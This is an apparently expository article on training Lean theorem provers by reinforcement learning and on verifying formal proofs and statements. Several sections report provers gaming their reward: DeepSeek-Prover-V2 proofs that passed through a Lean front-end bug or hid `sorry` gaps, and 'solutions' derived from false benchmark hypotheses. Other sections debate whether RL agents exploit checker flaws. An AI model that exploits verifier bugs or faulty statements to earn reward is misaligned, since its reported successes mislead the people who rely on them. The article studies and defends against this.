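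The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each tactic's score. It adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `have`. Suppose again that Lean accepts two of eight attempts, and that one of the rejected proofs has five tactics and fails at the third. Each of its tokens starts with an advantage of −0.58. The program then adds −0.30 to the first tokens of tactics 1 and 2, and −0.35 to those of tactics 3, 4 and 5.

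Kim and Yun tested this on two 7-billion-parameter provers, with 64 attempts per problem. ProofNet is a collection of exercises from undergraduate textbooks.

| Prover and test | Before | Pass or fail only | With tactic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

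The largest benefit over pass-or-fail training, 1.3 percentage points, amounts to about three of miniF2F's 244 problems.

Kim and Yun's own tests suggest that much of the gain on miniF2F comes from the extra credit placed on the choice of tactic, and little of it from knowing which tactic failed. When they gave every tactic in a rejected proof the same penalty, discarding Lean's information about where the proof went wrong, STP-Lean still solved 58.7 percent of miniF2F. With 32 attempts it did slightly better than under the full method, though it did about one point worse on ProofNet. When they kept the different penalties but spread the extra credit over all of a tactic's tokens, the miniF2F score fell to 57.8 percent.

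Ji and colleagues had tried a different refinement, adding bonuses to the reward for certain qualities of accepted proofs. A bonus based on the number of tactics raised the miniF2F score from 68.4 to 69.2 percent. Bonuses for using powerful automatic tactics and for closing goals quickly lowered it to 68.0 and 67.2 percent. Each of these differences is also no more than three problems, so the plain verdict has so far been hard to improve on. Because rejected proofs earned no bonus, the experiment is little evidence for or against Kim and Yun's idea of distinguishing good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt.

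### Learned judges

Another way to give credit for partial progress is to have a second model read and score each attempt. But training then favours whatever raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. The scoring model may give higher scores for confident comments or length. Neither helps a proof pass the kernel's check, because comments never become part of the proof term and a longer term still has to pass the same rules.

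To measure how well models judge formal proofs, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, assembled 250 pairs, each containing a correct proof and a faulty one. They made the faulty ones in five ways:

- changing one small detail of a correct proof
- adding comments that defend a wrong proof
- writing Python code instead of a Lean proof
- making mistakes typical of language models
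- writing a long, elaborate proof that fails

Each judge compared every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the correct proof both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25 percent. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8 percent. When it rated each proof separately, it gave the correct one the higher rating in 70.1 percent of pairs.

Some of the other judges seemed to rely on superficial clues. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, recognised the Python code every time but was right about only 2 percent of the long, elaborate proofs. Training a model to write proofs evidently does not teach it to judge them, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was trained to write proofs, nearly always chose whichever proof came first. It was right in 94.9 percent of cases when the correct proof came first and in 9.8 percent when it came second.

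These judges are about a year old, and current models would probably do better. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have had an advantage, since it helped produce the faulty proofs. More importantly, the benchmark measures whether judges can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, which Lean already does with little compute. It does not measure whether they can tell which of two failed proofs came closer to succeeding, which is the ability training would need.

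### The proofs that never reached the kernel

The training program relies on other software to pass the proof to the kernel and report the verdict. That software failed in 2025, although Ulusan and colleagues call rewards from a proof assistant "perfectly accurate".

The failure became public on 2 May 2025, soon after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Zhu (2025) reported that three of the model's solutions were wrong although Lean had accepted them. He had reduced them to a few lines that appeared to prove an obviously false statement. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the editor showed no errors or warnings for these lines, and the automatic build succeeded. Even lean4checker, which runs compiled proofs through the kernel again, reported no errors.

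The fault was a lost error message in Lean's *front end*, the software that reads a file, elaborates it and reports problems. When a tactic fails, Lean can fill the gap with a placeholder marked as belonging to an error it has already reported. It then suppresses further messages that involve the placeholder, so that one mistake does not produce dozens of messages. In the DeepSeek proofs, a tactic that searches the library found no proof and left such a placeholder without reporting an error. A second mistake then made Lean abandon the theorem, but Lean suppressed the error message because it involved the placeholder.

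The theorem therefore never reached the kernel, and Lean never added it to the theorems it had accepted. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. A later line that referred to it would fail with an "unknown identifier" error. But a program that treats no errors as success would count the problem as solved.

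Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised the case for DeepSeek's team. At least three reported solutions were affected, one from miniF2F and two PutnamBench solutions by the 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had apparently checked its proofs only through a program that sends code to Lean and returns the messages. Running lean4checker would not have helped, since there was no theorem for it to recheck. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. A program that Rob Lewis had written to grade students' homework would also have exposed it, because it looks for each required theorem in the submission. When Morrison and Lewis ran it on Zhu's example, it reported the theorem missing.

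Lean's developers had already fixed the original fault by accident. A change in version 4.13.0 let Lean continue after the second mistake, so it added the theorem and warned about the placeholder. On 3 May, however, Zhu found a variant that still produced no message in the then-current version. The developers had a fix two days later, in time for version 4.20.0.

The model may not have intended to cheat. In the miniF2F proof, the unfinished step was a failed attempt to prove a true inequality, and Rute suggested that the model may have regarded it as legitimate. Training can reinforce such a pattern anyway, because GRPO gives the largest advantage to rare successes, and any success on a statement the model cannot prove is a false one. If all eight attempts at such a statement fail, none of them affects the model. But if a fault in the checking lets one through, its advantage is 2.65, compared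 with 1.73 for each success in the earlier example.

### An audit of accepted proofs

More than a year later, the same model was still producing proofs with hidden gaps. Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms behind every accepted proof in the experiments with their tree search. They tested three provers on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two collections of physics problems. They found no accepted proof with a hidden gap from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover, and none from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on miniF2F or the physics problems. On PutnamBench, however, many of the DeepSeek model's accepted proofs depended on the axiom behind `sorry`:

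| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | With a hidden gap | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs, no search | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Complete proofs, no search | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Without search, quadrupling the number of attempts added four false solutions and one real one. Search found more of both. With 128 attempts, 43 percent of the solutions were false with search and 44 percent without it, so these results do not show that search makes the problem worse. Vamshi and Yang don't blame search either. The model was not learning during these tests, so it must have acquired the habit of producing false solutions earlier.

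Vamshi and Yang conclude that the 2025 fault persisted in Lean 4.15.0, the version they used, but the details suggest a somewhat different failure. In 2025 the theorem was missing, whereas here it existed and depended on `sorry`. Lean did warn about the placeholder when Morrison ran Zhu's example in version 4.15.0, so the checking server Vamshi and Yang used may have missed Lean's warning. In either case, listing the theorem's axioms exposes the gap.

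The problem file can also create a loophole. Benchmarks often state a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Lean then treats the theorem as available, so a model could "prove" it by citing it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out this loophole and recommends stating such problems with a different Lean command, which displays the statement without making it available, and using the strictest possible checks when computing rewards.

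### Protecting the reward

In the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?*, prompted by the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) proposed mixing false statements into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, something in the checking must be broken. Including both a statement and its negation works the same way, since a sound checker cannot accept proofs of both.

If developers discard every model that falls for one of these traps, they may end up selecting models that exploit flaws only on other statements. Rute added that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. The false statements should therefore be hard to tell from true ones.

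Rute preferred to improve the checking. He proposed a fast check for training, a stricter one for published results, and periodic strict checks of training proofs to find faults in the fast one. GasStationManager wanted the safest possible check in training from the start, because repairing a model after an expensive training run is harder. GasStationManager's concern is reasonable, but spot checks can achieve much of the same protection cheaply. If 1 percent of accepted proofs are false, strictly checking a random sample of 500 has a 99.3 percent chance of catching at least one:

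1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The sample would have to be larger for rarer exploits, and the strict check must not share the fast check's flaw.

GasStationManager also tried using language models as a second check. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each read the faulty miniF2F proof without access to Lean. Both identified the unfinished step, but they also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they could not follow. Such models could flag suspicious proofs for closer inspection, but using their judgement as the reward would bring back the problems of learned judges.

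### Do models look for flaws in the checker?

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote in his 2026 slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Ammanamanchi and colleagues likewise predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI agents in general will learn to defeat a flawed formal check if they have to get past it.

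But Joachim Breitner, who created the verified checker con-leche, calls the concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

Distinguishing the front end from the kernel makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Breitner was discussing bugs in the kernel and in external checkers, and the DeepSeek proofs never reached either. So it could both be true that a model exploited the front end and that no model has attacked the kernel unprompted. AI systems did help find kernel bugs in 2026, but people had set up at least some of those searches to look for such bugs.

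However, Breitner wrote of bugs "in Lean", which includes the front end. He was also describing an agent that chooses to look for a bug to avoid writing a proof, and nothing in the DeepSeek case shows such a choice. The model may have stumbled on a pattern that passed, and training could then have made it more common. De Moura's warning covers both a deliberate search and an accidental discovery, which have the same result for anyone relying on the reward.

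The lack of known attacks on the kernel is only weak evidence that models won't attempt them, because a proof that exploits a kernel bug looks like any other success and outsiders rarely see the millions of attempts made during training. Kernel bugs are probably harder to hit by accident than the DeepSeek pattern, which needed only a standard tactic and a second mistake. The Collatz bug, for example, involved a complicated kind of inductive type. AI companies could look for direct evidence by using the repaired kernel to recheck proofs that their models wrote in training before the kernel repairs of 2026. If a proof passed the old kernel but failed the new one because a bug had been fixed, a model had exploited the kernel during training, whether or not it was looking for a flaw.

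## Checking that the formal statement is the intended one

Even a checker with no bugs can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof term, not the exercise or conjecture that the statement should express. Giving it the English text would not help, because the kernel can only apply rules of logic to precisely defined terms. Somebody outside the kernel has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English text.

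Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Kevin Buzzard discusses a plausible Lean version in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With the variables in a different order, it looks like this:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

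The sign `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` is Lean's type of natural numbers. Lean accepts this definition without complaint. But `ℕ` includes 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides of the equation are 0. The statement is therefore false, and a short proof refutes it:

```lean
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The two `norm_num` calls check that 3 ≤ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To repair the statement, its writer has to add the assumption that a, b and c are positive.

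A sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement, so a mistake that makes the statement false cannot lead to a false success. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the writer of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean meant to assume `0 < a` but typed `a < 0`, no natural number would satisfy the assumption. The statement would then be true because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

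### Common faults

Most faults in formal statements are small slips, such as a missing hypothesis. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, 997 points are given in the plane and the midpoint of every pair is coloured red. The task is to prove that at least 1,991 points are red. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that an early Lean version in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, only one point is red, so the formal statement was false.

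Another early CombiBench statement had contradictory hypotheses. It concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N, and expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. Zero is below N, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period in Lean and no word could satisfy the assumption. A model proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses, without proving anything about words.

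Sometimes a translator drops part of the question. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. Several widely used versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality, so a prover can get full credit without answering the second part.

Lean's subtraction on natural numbers can change the meaning of a statement because it returns 0 when the result would be negative. One exercise defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In the Lean version t is a natural number, so 4 − 24 gives 0 and P is 180. P is also 180 there for every other permitted t, so it is never 160 and the stated answer is wrong.

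Division by zero, which gives zero in Lean, can add solutions to an equation. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, started a forum discussion in which one participant struggled with a miniF2F problem about the equation

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53.

The answer is x = 3/4. On paper x cannot be −3, because 2/(3 + x) would divide by zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so at x = −3 the left side equals 8/3. The right side is 144/53, so the formal statement is still true, but its proof has to rule out −3 and two other values that a person would never consider. If the right side had been 8/3, Lean would have accepted x = −3 as a solution to an equation that has none on paper.

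In the same discussion, Joseph Myers, who writes formal statements of Olympiad problems, described how he avoids this. If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds the assumption that the divisor is not zero. If the conclusion contains a division, the prover also has to show that the divisor is not zero. He leaves out these conditions only where they are obvious.

Lean can also hide a mistake by filling in something the writer forgot. When the `autoImplicit` setting is on, Lean treats an undeclared name as a variable that can stand for anything. One ProverBench statement gives the derivative of eˣ at x = e but never defines e, so the formal statement covers every real number. It happens to be true. In another, the undeclared name was z, and the result was false. Niels Voss refuted it in one line. It was one of the first three problems he looked at, and he found faults in the other two as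 well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the setting off, so that an undeclared name causes an error.

Provers can benefit from such faults. A miniF2F problem about the fourth root of 11 wrote the root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean treated 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, the problem's hypothesis became 1 = 1/5. Thomas Zhu, who had also reported DeepSeek's missing theorems, noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" the problem from this false hypothesis. He suspected that the model had learned to exploit such errors during training. Stricter proof checking would not have caught the error in the statement, because the proof is valid.

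Deciding whether a missing hypothesis matters can require mathematical work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a formal textbook exercise for leaving out the hypothesis that a vector space has finite dimension, which they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only in zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The formal version differs from the textbook, but it is a true and more general theorem.

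### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in all. Many problems appear several times in this total because the versions overlap. The auditors wrote programs that inspect formal statements for common hazards. For subtraction, for example, the check works like this:

1. The program finds an expression a − b in the natural numbers.
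2. It writes down the condition that makes the subtraction safe, b ≤ a.
3. It tries to prove this condition from the theorem's hypotheses with standard tactics.
4. If it fails, it reports a finding.

Other programs try small values in search of a counterexample, try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or look for added axioms. Together they reported 4,833 findings. The auditors class 398 of them as mechanically certified, meaning that a program established the defect without relying on human judgement.

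| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The larger number counts warnings. One problem can cause several, and a statement may rule out the hazard in a way the program did not detect. The most common warning, with 1,518 cases, was a possible division by zero.

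Half of the certified defects, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. One exercise describes a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and asks for a formula for T. The Lean version declares T(1, 0) = 3 as an axiom about every linear function, including the one that is zero everywhere, which implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived the contradiction in one line. Other axioms in ProverBench seem only to restate an earlier part of the same exercise, so some of the 199 may be true. In either case, a prover that is allowed to cite the axiom has less to prove.

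The auditors also asked language models to weed out false alarms. On 55 warnings that people had labelled, the best model was right 83 percent of the time. This is a modest improvement, since approving every warning would have scored 76 percent, the share that were genuine.

Language models can also compare the English problem with the Lean statement and look for mismatches that no mechanical check can find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 percent of the known errors, and GPT-5.2 found 91 percent. But 70 percent of the errors Claude flagged were false alarms, as were 76 percent of those GPT-5.2 flagged. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Even these models can narrow down what a human expert has to read, but their approval is weak evidence that a statement is right.

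Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. The auditors took 20 problems with certified defects that made them impossible to prove, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none of them to solving 3, and Kimina-Prover-8B from none to 2. In ProofNet, some statements were easier than the textbook exercises, so the provers' success rates fell on ProofNet#, a version that people had corrected. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the problems are sound. Papers also often omit which version of miniF2F they used, which makes small differences between published scores hard to interpret.

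### Code that proves a different theorem

Benchmark problems are short, and an expert can usually judge the formal statement of one in a few minutes. Formal statements of research results are harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

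OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were still incomplete. He has no particular reason to think the other statements are wrong, but nobody had yet checked them all systematically. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered all the main theorems and that someone had checked the formal statements.

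Even when the code states the main theorem, the statement can depend on a lot of other code. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In this classification, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The final statement is a few lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of Lean mathematics. The statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 of those lines, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define.

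AI systems write and review Tau Ceti's code, according to its Reservoir page, though people control its roadmaps and can raise issues. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A proof that passes the checker is good evidence against some errors in the formal statement but useless against others. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, claims that every such group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim would be false and no proof could pass. But if one of the families had been defined so loosely that it contained every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and its proof would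 pass easily.

An unproved conjecture lacks even this evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Until someone proves or refutes the statement, people have to judge it by reading its definitions and proving simpler facts about them.

### Does a checked theorem validate the written proof?

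*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it may provide no support for the original written proof, even if the formal statement is correct. A model usually receives the formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel never compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, the model can only succeed by departing from that proof.

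They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

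Bastounis and colleagues' main example is far larger. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, develop a singularity. Quanta Magazine reported that about 10,000 AI agents had produced the proof and that Lean had checked it. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean formalization of more than 423,500 lines. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ.

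One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function on a torus, N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, with a larger |k| for a faster wave. Apart from constant factors, the paper's count runs as follows:

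1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most |k|^−(m + 4).
2. Solving for φ can multiply that size by |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by |k|^m.
4. This leaves |k|^−3, and the sum of |k|^−3 over all pairs except (0, 0) is finite.

The Lean proof ends with |k|^−4, so it needs one more derivative of F than the paper does. The paper's count is right, because in two dimensions any decay faster than |k|^−2 gives a finite sum. But readers have to confirm that from the paper's argument, because Lean checked only the weaker bound.

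The second mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term by the local size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and the proof derives it differently.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), which discusses the dispute, likewise treats the mismatches only as evidence of how well the written proof and the Lean code correspond.

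For anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, a proof of a correct formal statement is enough, whatever the prose contains. The Lean proof reached the final theorem without the paper's sharper bound, so the theorem does not need it. Villatoro (2026) also argues in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* that people should validate the code and not the paper.

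But Villatoro overstates the task in adding that a conceptual error in any line of the code would destroy the proof, so that only a well-funded team of mathematicians could confirm it. The kernel has checked every inference, and a badly defined concept can change the theorem's meaning only if the final statement depends on it. A lemma that proves less than its name suggests does no harm to the theorem. The team would need to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually a small part of the code.

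The reply does not cover the rest of the paper. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere cannot cite the Lean proof for it, and a student cannot assume that a step in the paper is valid because the theorem is true. In this respect, Bastounis and colleagues are right that the paper needs ordinary peer review.

The reply also fails if the formal statements are wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined that book and could not find one accurate formalization. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

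A faithful translation of the official wording can still miss the question people cared about. OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through "a controversial loophole".

Bastounis and colleagues also argue theoretically that no program can always translate faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no such smallest number. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets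 n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the textbook's r is undefined. For general equations of this kind, no program can determine in every case whether n exists, even with a device that solves Turing's halting problem.

The theorem rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but not a cautious one, which could require a proof that n exists before translating. Such a translator would reject some valid texts but would never make this mistake. In practice, however, a system rewarded only for code that Lean accepts earns no reward for rejecting a text.

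### How to check a statement

A reader who wants to rely on a formal theorem can check its statement without reading the proof. This check has five steps, and in a long project most of the work is in the second and third.

1. **Read the statement.** Write out in words what each hypothesis and the conclusion mean in Lean, and compare the result with the original. Every part of the question should be there, every variable should have the right type, and "for all" and "there exists" should come in the right order. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's forum, shows how easily the order goes wrong. An early Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem asked whether a given problem has a smooth solution or breaks down, and Kim Morrison pointed out that the given problem already included the initial data. The real question is whether *every* starting state stays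 smooth or *some* starting state breaks down. For a single starting state, "it stays smooth or it doesn't" is close to a truism.

2. **Trace the definitions.** Look up each term in the statement, then the terms in its definition, and continue until only familiar library concepts remain. Lean's `#print` command displays a definition. Names are no guide to meaning, as Buzzard's `FermatsLastTheorem` shows.

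3. **Test the definitions on known cases.** Suppose a model defines a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself:

```lean
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

example : MyPrime 1 := fun d hd => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp hd)
```

The second line proves that 1 is prime under this definition, which is wrong by the modern convention. If 1 is prime, "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" becomes easier to prove, because 8 can be written as 7 + 1. The claim that every number has only one factorization into primes becomes false, because 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A good test of a sporadic group's definition would be to prove that the group has the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest, M₁₁. But a participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thread expected that defining the sporadic groups would be easy and proving anything about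 the definitions much harder.

4. **Try to refute the statement.** Start with 0, 1, empty sets and other extreme cases. Then look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, because one such example proves that they do not contradict each other. A suspiciously short proof is a warning as well. Harmonic's Aristotle solved problem 124 from Paul Erdős's collection by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found its trivial proof.

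5. **Prefer definitions from Mathlib.** Human experts have reviewed them, and other people's theorems test them continually. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. If a project needs its own version of a Mathlib concept, its authors can prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. ProofNet originally spelled out what a "perfect set" is because Mathlib had no such definition, and its successor uses the one that Mathlib later added. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but Lean needs a proof.

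It also helps if the person or system that writes the statement has no stake in the proof. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) argues that researchers should test provers on formal statements written independently of the system under test. Rute (2025) favours "challenge files", which contain an agreed statement with its proof left open, so that a program can compare a submission with it. An error in such a file would mislead everyone who relied on it, so the file needs the same careful reading first.

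## Checking a finished proof from an untrusted source

A reader who is satisfied with a formal statement still has to check that the accompanying code proves it. How much checking this takes depends on who wrote the code. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, calls a proof *honest* if its author meant to write a valid one. An honest proof may contain mistakes or run into bugs in tactics, but nothing in it exists only to get around the checks. *Malicious* code is written to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or take over the computer, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class.

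The Lean Language Reference's advice on untrusted proofs became stricter during 2026. In June, it described its strongest check, a program called comparator, as necessary only in high-risk cases such as competitions with large rewards. By November, it recommended comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which includes every unreviewed proof from a model.

Buzzard's post on Xena offers a checklist of four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem "was checked in Lean":

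1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question calls for careful reading. Programs can answer most of the other three.

### Check marks in the editor

Lean's usual editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once its proof is complete. They mean that Lean has elaborated the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it, based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If a tactic fails or the proof contains `sorry`, the editor shows an error or a warning instead. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance.

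This is enough for everyday work on one's own proofs, but the check marks don't reveal problems in what a proof depends on. A theorem with a complete proof still gets its check marks if the proof cites a lemma that ends in `sorry` or if an imported file declares a false axiom.

Opening an untrusted file in the editor is unsafe because Lean runs code in the file while processing it. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, compared the danger to ILOVEYOU, the email virus of 2000. In the same forum thread, Niels Voss pointed out that a malicious file could modify the installed copy of Lean so that it always accepted certain proofs.

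### Building the code in a sandbox

To answer the second question, the reader builds the whole project from its source code inside a sandbox. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox because it could in theory have deleted all his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the build succeeded there.

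A successful build shows that Lean processed the code and reported no errors. It does not rule out placeholders, which cause only warnings, or added axioms. A build also succeeded despite DeepSeek's missing theorems.

A build can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by an AI model checked its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's four questions. Two no longer compiled because newer releases of Lean had changed how some tactics behaved. Both compiled again after small repairs to the proofs, with no change to any statement.

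A project is best built with the version of Lean its author used. An old version lacks the latest kernel fixes, but the reader can export the finished proof and run a newer checker on it. Sutherland (2026) did this in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* with a proof built under Lean 4.33.1.

### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems that it cites. It therefore exposes the hidden gaps that the check marks miss. An ordinary theorem depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones:

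- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. With it, one can prove that `p ∧ q` equals `q ∧ p`, although the kernel does not treat them as the same by calculation.
- `Quot.sound` concerns types that treat certain objects as the same. If someone builds the hours on a clock by grouping whole numbers that differ by a multiple of 12, this axiom makes 1 and 13 the same hour.
- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and supplies a member, without any method for finding it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that for every statement p, either p or "not p" holds.

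Any other name in the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it depends on, is unfinished. Most other names are axioms that somebody declared, so the theorem holds only if those axioms do.

The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even if the file does not. Artificial Wasteland describes a one-line theorem about remainders that depended on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in 4.36.0. Lean's automatic search had started using a different library proof of a routine fact, and that proof relied on `Classical.choice`. Eight theorems on the site came to depend on the same axiom. Most mathematicians would not mind, but the site's pages had described the proofs as not using it.

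The list is reliable for a file written in good faith. As Voss noted, a malicious file can tamper with the command that prints the list, so the list for an untrusted proof should come from a separate program that the file's code cannot reach.

### Calculations by compiled code

Some proofs depend on a long calculation, such as a test of whether a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` offers a shortcut:

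1. It takes a program that determines whether the statement is true.
2. Lean compiles the program to machine code and runs it.
3. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom recording that result.

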